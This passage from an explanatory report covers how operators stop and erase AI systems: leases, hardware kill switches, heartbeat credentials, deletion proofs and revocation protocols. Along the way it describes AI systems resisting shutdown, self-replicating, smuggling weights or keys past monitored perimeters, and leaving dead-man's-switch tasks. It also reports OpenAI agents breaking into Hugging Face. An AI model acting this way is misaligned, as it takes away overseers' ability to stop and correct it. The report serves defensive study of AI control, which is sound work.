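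All of this depends on having a hardware watchdog. Linux also offers a software watchdog, but it runs inside the operating system it monitors and may never fire if that system crashes.

A database cluster is an easier case than a remote AI system because its servers may hang but don't resist being shut down. Fencing is also meant to protect data, so a fenced server keeps the data on its drives and often restarts within minutes. An operator who uses fencing on an AI system also has to keep the server from restarting.

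### Galaxy 15

On April 5, 2010, the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands from its operator, Intelsat, but its transmitters stayed on. As it drifted out of position towards other companies' satellites, it could pick up and rebroadcast signals meant for those satellites, so the companies had to plan around it. Intelsat sent well over 100,000 commands without success.

In December the satellite lost its lock on the Earth, its solar panels no longer faced the Sun properly, and its battery ran flat. On December 23 the loss of power reset the unit that handles commands, and Galaxy 15 began responding to them again. Intelsat later returned it to service.

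Intelsat knew more about whether its machine was running than the operator in the example, since anyone with a suitable dish could tell that Galaxy 15 was still on. But the satellite had no time limit on operating without contact. Its flat battery acted as a watchdog only after more than eight months, later than engineers had predicted. A separate timer that switched off the transmitters after a week without a valid command would have ended the interference then.

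The same timer could also have silenced a healthy satellite because of a fault on the ground, which would have angered customers. The satellite worked again after its reset, and a similar recovery would be a problem for someone trying to erase an AI system. A server that restarts after a power cut may load the system again automatically.

### Licences built into AI chips

Several groups want to build a lease into the chip itself. The best-known early proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Knight (2024) writes in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* that a government or an international regulator could issue chip licences, renew them periodically, and cut off a user's access to AI training by refusing to renew. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Knight that a licence could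 also depend on a model passing a safety test.

CNAS wrote mainly about national security and export controls, and nobody has used its licensing scheme for AI. According to Axios, chips with related features exist, but CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attackers. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism on every advanced AI chip. Otherwise a system locked out of one data centre could run in another.

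*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general design called FlexHEG. Each accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure with a secure processor that controls everything going in and out. At regular intervals, for example every three months, the secure processor must install a firmware update signed by several independent parties, or it blocks the accelerator. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside and permanently disables the accelerator, perhaps by blowing many microscopic fuses.

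This has two drawbacks as a way to stop a particular AI system. First, three months is a very long lease, although Petrie and colleagues want the interval to be adjustable. Second, to prevent regulators from using the updates to impose ever stricter rules, a chip's owner could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. An eight-accelerator server might well fall within that limit, and then losing contact wouldn't stop it at all.

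In 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected the research and development to take several years. They were also working on a prototype made of off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements.

Petrie's later design is closer to a true dead man's switch. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing.

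1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce and the chip passes it to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. At zero, the block halts the logic that it controls.

An attacker who disables one block gains almost nothing, because the remaining blocks still spoil the computation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The blocks hold only the public key that checks the licences, so they contain no secret to steal. They also start with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on, so a server with such chips could not resume computing after a power cut until it had new licences, which would have solved the restart problem.

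The allowance counts operations rather than seconds, so a licence that lasts a day at full speed lasts ten days at a tenth of the speed, and a chip that stays powered but does nothing keeps its allowance indefinitely. Somebody could also hold back a valid licence and install it weeks later if the block hadn't replaced its nonce. An operator who has lost contact can therefore calculate how much computing the AI system has left, but not when it must have stopped. The advantage of counting operations is that the block doesn't need a clock, which somebody could slow down.

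Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work. If the failure lasts longer, the nonces and licences could travel by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site. Licences of that length are sensible for a regulator who wants to control thousands of stolen chips, and Petrie's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. But waiting days for a licence to expire is rather slow for an operator with one dangerous server.

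The nonces could also carry data out of an otherwise isolated data centre, at about 10 kB per request. The example server's eight accelerators, each making two requests a day, would send 160 kB a day. At that rate, smuggling out the weights file would take more than 2,000 years, even compressed to 125 GB, but a password would easily fit in one request.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks this design as the most detailed proposal for a hardware kill switch, but describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. New chips take years to design and make, and replacing the old ones takes even longer. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering, privacy, cost and lead time among the problems researchers still need to work on.

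### The case against built-in kill switches

NVIDIA would have to build most of these chips and doesn't want to. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects any control that can disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. According to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025), David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He pointed out that NVIDIA's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

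Reber had a commercial reason to be emphatic. China's internet regulator had just summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator wanted documents about a supposed backdoor in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for Chinese data centres. Reber's cautionary example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government promoted in the 1990s and whose keys it could obtain.

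The argument is strong against a secret switch with a single key. Petrie accepts much of it, since his list of threats includes the theft of the signing keys, which would unlock every chip, and the destruction of all copies of them, which would disable every chip permanently. He proposes storing backups of the keys in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use them. Unlike ordinary chips, chips with a dead man's switch also let attackers turn off a data centre by blocking its renewals, without breaking any cryptography.

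But Reber's objection is much weaker when the owner knows about the lease and controls it. If an operator puts a ten-minute lease on its own server, the lease isn't a backdoor. NVIDIA seems to accept this distinction, because a year after Reber's post it announced Sentry, which lets customers cut off their own AI agents.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Leases on an agent's credentials don't require new chips. Many agents start sub-agents to do parts of a task, and these may keep working after somebody stops the parent agent. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls the sub-agents still running "zombie agents" and proposes a way to cut them off even when the network has failed.

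Every 10 seconds, the parent agent signs a short heartbeat containing the number of the current 10-second period. When a sub-agent requests access to a service, the service sends it a nonce, which the sub-agent signs together with its parent's latest heartbeat. The service checks both signatures with keys it already has, without contacting anyone else. It then compares the period number with its own clock and refuses access if the heartbeat is too old.

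After the parent stops, a sub-agent can keep its access for at most

W_max + Δh + ε

where W_max is the greatest age that the service accepts, Δh is the time between heartbeats and ε is the clock error. Deochake's recommended settings give a worst case of 40 seconds, while an ordinary access token can last an hour, or 90 times as long. ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, also relies on leases, but checking whether one is still valid means contacting ZooKeeper over the network. With signed heartbeats, any service that has the parent's public key can check for itself.

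Deochake tested the scheme with agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Stopping the agent at the top cut off 49 agents on four levels within the predicted time. Malicious instructions hidden in the agents' input got past the software safeguards, but no agent managed to use a tool after its credentials had expired. The checks added 0.71% to the time of each tool call. These are a researcher's own tests of a new protocol, so they show that it can work but provide little evidence of how well it would resist determined attackers.

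Lost contact and deliberate shutdown look the same to the service, so a network fault between parent and sub-agents stops legitimate work. Deochake suggests several remedies, including a grace period, and reports that they reduce wrongful refusals to 0.01% even when the network loses many messages. But a grace period also lets a zombie agent keep its access longer, so an operator should add it to the 40 seconds.

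The scheme also fails if somebody steals the parent's signing key, since the thief can then produce heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake wants parents to keep the key in protected hardware, but that may not be enough. An AI system that can't read the key but can ask the hardware to sign with it could collect next month's heartbeats before anybody stops it. To prevent this, the hardware would need its own clock and would have to refuse to sign for future periods.

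When the heartbeats end, the AI system loses access to the services that check them, but the server may keep computing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that an expired credential doesn't undo work a service has already accepted. Their protocol never treats a timeout as confirmation that everything has stopped. If evidence is missing, it reports the result as "indeterminate".

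### The price of a short lease

A lease can't distinguish an emergency from a network fault, so it will sometimes shut down a healthy system. Suppose the link to the example server fails twelve times a year, for five minutes on average, and the lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most outages are short and long ones quickly become rare. The chance that an outage lasts longer than L minutes is e^(−L/5). If the server renews its lease almost continuously, the expected number of false shutdowns a year is

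12 · e^(−L/5)

The next table compares this with the operator's waiting time, again allowing 30 seconds to stop. The last column matters if the AI system blocks the renewals but can still send out its own data at 10 Gbit/s.

| Lease | Wait after the last grant | False shutdowns a year | Copies of the 500 GB file that could leave during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90 seconds | 9.8 | 0.2 |
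| 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 30 minutes | 30.5 minutes | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| 60 minutes | 60.5 minutes | 0.00007 | 9.1 |

Lengthening the lease from ten minutes to thirty removes nearly all the false shutdowns, which seems worthwhile if the operator is mainly worried about a system that keeps computing. If the operator is worried about the weights being copied out, only the leases of five minutes or less end before a complete copy could get out.

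The server also needs to renew its lease often. If it renews a ten-minute lease every five minutes, an outage may begin when only five minutes remain, and the expected number of false shutdowns rises from 1.6 to 2.8 a year. Renewing every minute lowers it to 1.8.

The table's figure for the 60-minute lease is too low, because real outages don't follow an exponential curve. If a digger cuts the cable once in ten years and the repair takes a day, that alone causes 0.1 false shutdowns a year, more than a thousand times the number in the table. Lengthening the lease to cover a day would defeat its purpose. It is better to send renewals over a second route as well, such as a mobile or satellite connection. Renewal messages are tiny, so this route can be slow and cheap. If it fails independently of the main link and works 99% of the time, a ten-minute lease causes about one false shutdown in 60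 years.

The lease is safe even if that second route isn't perfectly independent, because a fault that blocks both channels only causes an unnecessary shutdown. When the operator had to interpret silence, the same fault could hide a surviving system.

Even rare shutdowns become a daily nuisance in a large fleet. If 1,250 servers have separate links and each shuts down an average of 1.6 times a year, the fleet has more than five shutdowns a day. Staff who have to restart machines that often will be tempted to lengthen the leases or disable them. An operator who doesn't notice the change will then wait 630 seconds with no assurance that the machine has shut down.

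### Stopping the system or destroying its key

An expired lease shows that the AI system should have stopped, but its weights may still be intact. What remains depends on what the timer does when the lease ends.

| What happens when the lease ends | What is left on the server | After a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The chips refuse to compute | The weights file, which other chips can still run | The operator renews the lease |
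| The power goes off | The weights file on the drives | Somebody restarts the server |
| The timer destroys the server's copy of the storage key, and the operator has another | Encrypted data that the server can't read | The operator sends the key again |
| The timer destroys the only copy of the key | Encrypted data that nobody can read | The data is gone, unless there is a backup |

The chip licensing proposals belong in the top row. They would stop the example server's accelerators, but someone could move its drives to a machine with older chips that don't need a licence.

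Destroying the key when the lease ends erases the system. In the earlier calculation, the order had a 0.9 chance of arriving and the wipe a 0.95 chance of working, so the chance of erasure was 0.855. If the end of the lease starts the same wipe, the order no longer has to arrive. Even if the timer fails once in a thousand times, the chance of erasure is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.95, and this estimate doesn't depend on the operator receiving a reply.

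If the expiry of a ten-minute lease erased the only copy of the key, though, network faults would destroy the server's data 1.6 times a year. Few operators would accept this for a training run that had taken months.

The operator can avoid most of that drawback by keeping a second copy of the key. The server holds its own copy only in the timer's temporary memory, which loses its contents when power is cut. When the lease ends, the timer cuts power to itself, the accelerators and system memory. The server then can't read its drives until the operator sends the key back. After a network fault, the operator sends it and work resumes.

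To erase the AI system, the operator waits for the lease to expire and then destroys the second copy too. Staff can watch and check that step in the operator's own building, so the lost connection no longer matters. The usual conditions for cryptographic erasure still apply, and they must hold throughout the lease.

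## Copies and delegated work that outlive the wiped machine

Suppose the lease in the example runs out, staff watch a colleague destroy the last copy of the storage key, and nobody can ever read the server's ten drives again. If an engineer copied the 500 GB weights file to another data centre last month, the AI system can still run there. It may also have left work with other companies' services, such as a scheduled job or a queued payment, and that work can go ahead without it.

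### Where the other copies are

Most copies of a model exist for ordinary reasons. A popular model runs on many servers at once, each with its own copy of the weights, and a careful company also keeps backups.

| Copy | Who controls it | How a wipe can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas on other servers | The operator | One server was away for repair when the order went out |
| Backups | The operator or a storage company | The backup is offline, or has its own key |
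| Training checkpoints | The team that trained the model | Somebody moved them to cheaper storage after the run |
| Compressed or retrained versions | Research and product teams | Nobody listed them as copies |
| Weights on customers' servers | The customers | The operator can only ask for their deletion |
| Stolen weights | The thief | The operator may not know about the theft |
| Published weights | Everyone who downloaded them | Nobody has a complete list |

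The operator can search its own storage for files with the same hash as the weights, but this finds only exact copies. The compressed 125 GB version and a version trained for one more step would both have different hashes, though either could do most of what the original did.

Suppose the operator knows of 50 copies, and each wipe has a 0.01 chance of missing its target. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

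1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or about 39%. Perfect evidence about one of the 50 machines barely changes this. The other 49 copies are still in doubt, and the chance falls only from 39.5% to 38.9%. To bring it below 1%, the operator would need a miss rate of about one in 5,000 for every copy.

The misses may not be independent, because the same team often wipes all the copies with the same script. However the misses are related, the chance that at least one copy survives is between 1% and 50%. It is 1% if the misses always happen together, but then if any copy survives, all 50 do. Even one survivor is a problem, because a link like the one in the example can send a complete copy to a new server every 400 seconds.

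This calculation leaves out copies that the operator doesn't know about. If there is an independent 10% chance that one exists, the chance that at least one copy survives rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.605, or about 46%. Even flawless wiping of the known copies can't bring that chance below 10%. If the operator has published the weights, somebody else almost certainly still has a copy, and wiping the operator's own servers won't erase it.

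### Copies that the AI system makes itself

An AI system with a motive to avoid erasure could make one of the unknown copies. It would have to get its weights out, find a machine with enough accelerators, start itself there and keep the machine running. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on steps like these. In late 2025 it reported that the success rate in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, but it considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

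Models have improved a lot since then, so the 60% figure may well understate what current models can do in the same tests. The caveat about real conditions is also weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face.

Still, an agent can break into a company without copying any weights. The program that directs an agent usually sends requests to a model on other machines, so the program can spread widely while the weights stay where they are. Running a copy of the example's full weights file takes at least seven of the server's accelerators, and running the compressed one takes two. Without that hardware the copy can't run, but it can stay on a disk for years until somebody loads it.

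### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

A data centre cannot prove to a distant verifier, through messages alone, that it has deleted the weights and kept no copy. A dishonest data centre can copy the weights to a spare drive, store it offline, and then follow the deletion protocol exactly as an honest one would. The verifier receives the same messages from both, so it has to accept both or reject both. Cryptography in the messages can't fix this, because the dishonest data centre really does carry out every step of the protocol.

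The memory-filling proofs don't get round the argument, because the drive in the cupboard isn't part of the memory they fill.

Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the decryption key, would make an encrypted file on a drive in a cupboard unreadable without anybody having to find it. But a surviving copy of the key could still decrypt the file, and any decrypted copy of the weights would still be usable, so confirming erasure would also require ruling out copies of both.

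### Quantum certified deletion

The cupboard argument holds only if the holder can copy the data first. Ordinary data can always be copied, but quantum states in general can't. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use this fact to build an encryption scheme in which the recipient can prove deletion.

Their scheme uses qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A sender can write a 0 or a 1 into a qubit in either of two ways, called the computational basis and the Hadamard basis. Anyone who measures the qubit in the sender's basis gets the right bit, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random bit and destroys the original bit.

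Leaving out the error correction, the scheme works like this.

1. Alice writes random bits into a series of qubits, some in each basis. Her list of bases is part of the secret key.
2. She scrambles her message with a second random string and a hash of the bits in the computational basis. She sends Bob the scrambled message and all the qubits.
3. To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in the Hadamard basis and sends Alice the results, which are ordinary bits.
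4. Alice checks the positions where she used the Hadamard basis, and accepts if Bob's bits are right.

Bob's measurement destroys the bits encoded in the computational basis, which he would need to decrypt the message. He can't avoid measuring those qubits because he doesn't know which ones they are.

Suppose he cheats by measuring k qubits in the computational basis, and Alice chose each basis with equal probability. Each of the k qubits has a one in two chance of being one that Alice checks, and if it is, Bob's answer is wrong half the time. With no noise in the equipment, he passes with probability

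(3/4)^k

which is about 0.3% for 20 qubits and less than one in a million for 50.

Cleverer cheats are possible, for instance by entangling the qubits with others that Bob keeps. Broadbent and Islam's proof covers these too. It relies on an uncertainty relation which, leaving out a small allowance for failure, is

H_min(X | E) + H_max(Z | Z′) ≥ n

Here n is the number of qubits. X is what Alice would get by measuring them in the computational basis, and E is whatever a cheating Bob has kept, so the first term measures how hard X is to guess from E. Z is what she would get in the Hadamard basis, and Z′ is Bob's answer, so the second term measures how much information about Z his answer lacks. A nearly perfect answer makes the second term small, so the first must be large, which means Bob has lost the bits he needed.

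This works only if Bob sends his answer before he gets the key. Broadbent and Islam point out that someone with both the key and the qubits could read the message without disturbing the qubits, and then produce a convincing proof of deletion.

A server that runs an AI system is in that position, because it has to decrypt the weights to use them and can then copy them as ordinary bits. The size of the file is also a problem, because the scheme needs at least one qubit for every bit of the message. The 500 GB file would take at least four trillion qubits, and the server would have to store them undisturbed until the wipe. Protecting only a 32-byte storage key would take far fewer qubits, but a server that had read the key could copy it.

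Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs a single-use shared secret key and a quantum link between the two parties. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) later removed some of these restrictions by extending the idea to public-key encryption and to ordinary, non-quantum communication.

The most relevant extension is to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a server that ran a model this way would never need the key. According to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), Khurana and Bartusek have constructed homomorphic schemes of this kind. But homomorphic encryption is still far too slow for a large model, even without the quantum part.

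Certified deletion might suit an encrypted backup better. A storage company that never has the key could prove that it had given up its copy, if it had memory that could hold the qubits. Certified deletion can't help with weights that already exist as ordinary files.

### What inventories and logs can support

Long before AI, inspectors had to deal with claims that something doesn't exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, discusses this problem for states that agree to limit AI. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of several kinds. It may also be able to explain believably what a known team does, but it can hardly show that no secret team exists.

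Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors deal with this. Inspectors start from a finite list of declared sites, objects and people, because it gives them definite claims to check. They search separately for omissions and contradictions in the list. They also track a scarce resource, such as computing power. The more of it they can match to permitted uses, the less can be left for hidden ones.

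The last method works for running copies of a model but not for stored ones. Nobody tracks every 500 GB of disk space in the world, whereas a large group of accelerators is expensive and somewhat harder to hide. Harack and colleagues note that even the count of accelerators can be wrong if a country makes chips in secret.

For an AI system, the declared list is an inventory of copies. It should record where each copy is, who holds it, which key encrypts it and any evidence of its erasure. Without an inventory, the operator couldn't have known there were 50 copies.

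Access logs help find unrecorded copies. Suppose the storage system holding the master copy has logged 212 complete reads of the weights file, and the operator can match 205 of them to server startups or scheduled backups. The other seven may have created unrecorded copies, so somebody should trace them. If all 212 match, nobody took an unexplained copy from the master, but somebody could have copied the file from a server that had loaded it.

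A log of key releases supports a stronger claim. Suppose every stored copy is encrypted with the same key, and a key service records each machine that receives it. Any readable copy outside the service must have come from one of those machines. If only eight of the 50 copies are on machines that received the key, the operator can focus on those eight and the key service, because the other 42 are unreadable once every copy of the key is gone. With the same 0.01 chance of a miss on each machine, the chance of a readable survivor falls from about 39% to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. This assumes that the key service erased its own copy of the key and that the AI system couldn't edit the log.

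Neither log covers weights that left a machine after it had decrypted them. The operator can find those only if it has monitored every exit from the data centre since the weights arrived. Harack and colleagues call a boundary monitored this way a digital perimeter and describe several ways to build one.

- An air gap removes every remote connection. Unplugging cables is easy, but blocking all radio and acoustic signals, and people who carry data out, is much harder.
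- Network verification uses trusted hardware to log all traffic and to send the verifier cryptographic commitments, short values that would expose any later change to the log. Gateways around groups of chips inside the building can do the same, so an attacker would have to fool at least two of them.
- A cryptographic boundary encrypts everything that leaves with two keys, one from the data centre and one from the verifier. Anybody can copy the result, but neither party can read it without the other.

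The two-key boundary could be very useful for erasure because the operator wouldn't need to find every copy. If the verifier destroyed its private key, any copy that had left through the gateway would become unreadable unless the two parties had already decrypted it.

Data can still leak through a perimeter, and Harack and colleagues give the example of hiding it in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers, where it looks like noise. An AI system that answered a million requests a day and hid 100 bytes in each answer would send out 100 MB a day. At that rate, it would need nearly three and a half years to send the compressed 125 GB copy, but it could send a storage key in one answer.

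The perimeter also depends on physical security, and Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody believed any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. A clean log is therefore good evidence that no copy left by the routes it covers, but if a foreign intelligence agency wants the model, it may have other ways to take it.

### Work that carries on without the agent

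Erasing every copy of an AI system's weights would still leave in place whatever the system had already set up. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lists examples from agents in tests. An agent may have passed work to another agent, scheduled a future action or started a program that runs independently. It may also have saved instructions or changed settings that affect other programs later.

Stopping the agent can trigger new activity. An agent could send a regular signal to a program that acts when the signal stops, like a dead man's switch, so a successful wipe would set it off. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends disabling the triggered task before stopping the agent, and having a trusted replacement take over any service that must continue. Both steps require records of what the agent started, stored where the agent can't change them.

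The agent's accounts can also outlast it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's session from removing its identity. After a revocation, the agent may still be registered with other services that trust it, and somebody could reactivate it. Full removal means deleting the agent from every access list and transferring or shutting down whatever it holds, such as a rented server.

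Zhu and Wang explain why the usual signs that a task has stopped can mislead. In their hypothetical example, a worker program does jobs for two separate authorities, A and B. Under A's authority, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then shuts down A's work and sees that the cancellation succeeded, the agent's access token is revoked, and its process has ended. But the queue accepted the message before the shutdown, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into, for example, a purchase.

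Killing the worker would prevent the purchase but also stop its legitimate jobs for B. If the worker keeps running, it can still act on A's old authority.

MCP and A2A, the standards that connect agents to tools and to one another, don't solve this because they treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. Zhu and Wang also cite tests by Sajjad Khan (2026), who found that agent software can leave tasks running after a cancellation or a timeout.

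### The cut, the fences and the certificates

Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to establish that a withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new, a state they call quiescence. For the worker in their example, the protocol would work roughly as follows.

1. The operator makes a cut, a permanent entry in a ledger that retires A's current authority. From then on, nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The entry also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent.
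2. The protocol finds everything that depends on the old authority, including tasks, queued messages, timers, credentials and reservations.
3. Each service installs a fence at the point where it commits to an action. After that, it refuses any action that relies on the old authority. If it accepted an action before the fence, it issues a receipt for it.
4. The worker may continue a job only if B's authority is sufficient without A's. It has to switch to B's authority in a single step, without enlarging the job. A job that needed both authorities must end.
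5. Each service signs a certificate that covers its fence, its remaining work and the messages it has sent and received.
6. A separate verifier combines the certificates. It issues an overall one only if every service on the list has reported on the same cut and every message is accounted for.

Both the cut and the fences are necessary. The cut stops new permissions, but an action the agent had already scheduled can still reach a service that has no fence. The fences do not affect actions a service accepted earlier, so those actions need receipts.

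The message count is needed because one service may truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and another that it has received nothing, while a message is still on its way between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique number. The numbers sent must match the list fixed at the cut, and each message must have exactly one outcome: accepted, refused or expired.

### Three verdicts

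The verifier can reach three verdicts.

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a working fence, and all earlier work is accounted for | The purchase reaches the provider, which refuses it |
| Not-Quiescent | Something specific is still live | The queue still holds the message |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | The provider doesn't reply |

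Any known live work makes the verdict Not-Quiescent, even if other evidence is missing. The verifier never changes either of the other verdicts to Quiescent because time has passed, retries have run out, or the agent reports that it has stopped.

Zhu and Wang justify this with a proof much like the cupboard argument. A service that can't list its remaining work and can't install a fence may have nothing left to do, or it may hold a delayed task that will act next week. The verifier observes the same things in both cases. If it ever declares success, it may do so while the task is still pending, and if it never does, it fails to recognize when the work is finished. Waiting helps only if the delayed task would become visible during the wait.

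An expiry date counts if the service enforces it with a trustworthy clock, as with a lease. Otherwise, the verdict may stay Indeterminate permanently. If the example server were on the list without a lease, its dead link alone would keep the verdict Indeterminate, even if the other services cooperated fully.

### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 scenarios with a local ledger and a real worker process. In the main comparison, the worker scheduled an action before the operator did anything, then tried to carry it out after acknowledging the cancellation.

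| What the operator did | Late actions that went through |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled it and made the cut, with no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled it, made the cut and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also held after a restart, and against a process that had opened the ledger before the cut and was working from old information. All 17 scenarios ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance, including the two with missing evidence, which stayed Indeterminate.

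They also wrote a separate program to check the records of each run. Its output matched all 17 results, and it rejected all 44 records that they had deliberately altered, for example by moving a message to after the cut. They had recalculated the hashes in the altered records, so the program could detect the changes only from inconsistencies in the recorded events.

These results show that the code works as its designers intended on cases they chose. The tests involved no outside companies, and the "actions" were harmless entries in the ledger. A real service would have to add fences, receipts and message numbers. If a service offered only an ordinary cancel button, the verdict would remain Indeterminate.

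The list of services has the same weakness as the inventory of copies. The proof assumes that the list is complete, so an agent with an account at an unlisted company could keep using that account after a Quiescent verdict. The proof also assumes that the services report honestly and that nobody has broken into them. Zhu and Wang state that the certificate doesn't mean that every process has stopped, that earlier actions have been reversed, or that the agent's information is gone. The certificate therefore can't replace evidence that the weights are gone.

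Zhu and Wang compare their protocol with Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), which deals with shutting down agents permanently. Lee's method, Bounded Agent Closure, sorts evidence into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, then checks it against a specification written beforehand. It relies on others to supply that evidence, whereas Zhu and Wang's protocol makes the cut, installs the fences and gathers the evidence itself. An operator could use both, with Lee's specification setting out what each service has to show.

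### When a surviving copy returns

A forgotten copy of an agent may come back online with the old agent's credentials. In their companion paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each successor inherits its permissions, together they can spend 200. If the operator later revokes the original while a descendant is offline, the descendant may return with a saved permission that still looks valid.

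In Zhu and Wang's design, a ledger divides the original allowance among the successors instead of copying it. Revoking an ancestor also cancels every permission that depends on it. If a descendant was offline at the time, the next participating service it tries to use checks the ledger and refuses. In their tests, the design made the expected decision in all 64 runs.

This is a useful second line of defence because it works even if no one finds the copy. However, it can't stop the copy from computing on its own hardware or using services that don't check the ledger.

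The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that an operator may have to leave much of this work to others. OpenAI could shut down the research prototype on its own machines, but that wouldn't stop a program that an agent had started on Hugging Face's systems or cancel a login it had stolen there. Only Hugging Face could check for those, and under Zhu and Wang's rules the verdict would stay Indeterminate until it had checked.

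## What shutdown and deletion orders require as proof

Regulators ordered companies to delete models years before the current proposals for an AI kill switch, and they required a signed statement as proof. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has issued such orders against companies that built models from data they had no right to use. Perez cites the FTC's May 2021 order against Everalbum as an example of an agency using its power to halt a technology.

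Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and had used some customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC gave the company 90 days to delete any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum also had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming the deletion. The FTC could ask for further records, but its order didn't require an outside expert to search the company's storage for leftover models.

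Later cases followed the same approach. In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to destroy models built from data that Kurbo's weight-loss app had collected from children without parental permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete the images and any models derived from them. It also had to tell the outside firms involved to do the same, although it couldn't delete anything on their servers itself.

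A sworn statement protects fairly well against lying, because a named person risks prosecution, but much less well against mistakes. An executive who repeats a faulty wipe report doesn't commit perjury if they honestly believe it. In the earlier example of 50 copies, an honest executive who swore that every copy was gone would be wrong about 39% of the time.

The FTC's wording also makes the search harder, because it covers every model that the data helped to produce, including compressed and retrained versions. Without records of which data went into which model, the executive can only guess whether the sworn statement is true.

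### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat of California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican of Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Lieu's website has a draft dated July 13. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced bill as having the same thresholds, reporting deadline and maximum fines as the draft.

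Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop a system's inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The rules would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company would be covered if it operated such a system, offered it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A thief secretly running stolen weights wouldn't be covered. The department could send an order to the developer, but the developer may be unable to stop the thief's copy.

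The draft defines "red-teaming" (adversarial testing) at some length but doesn't define "shut down". A company could take the phrase to mean ending the model's processes, cutting the power or removing the weights from every server. The department would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, but could publish them three months after the binding rules. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 was clearer. As Perez notes, it defined "full shutdown" to cover training as well as any copy or derivative of the model that the developer controlled.

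Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The draft lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
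- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

"As soon as practicable" after receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (data recorded about its operation), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the department that it had carried out the order.

Because the weights must be preserved, this is an order to stop a system, not to erase it. If the operator in the running example wiped the server, it would need another surviving copy of the weights to comply, and it might still destroy telemetry it was supposed to keep.

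### Confirmation and audit

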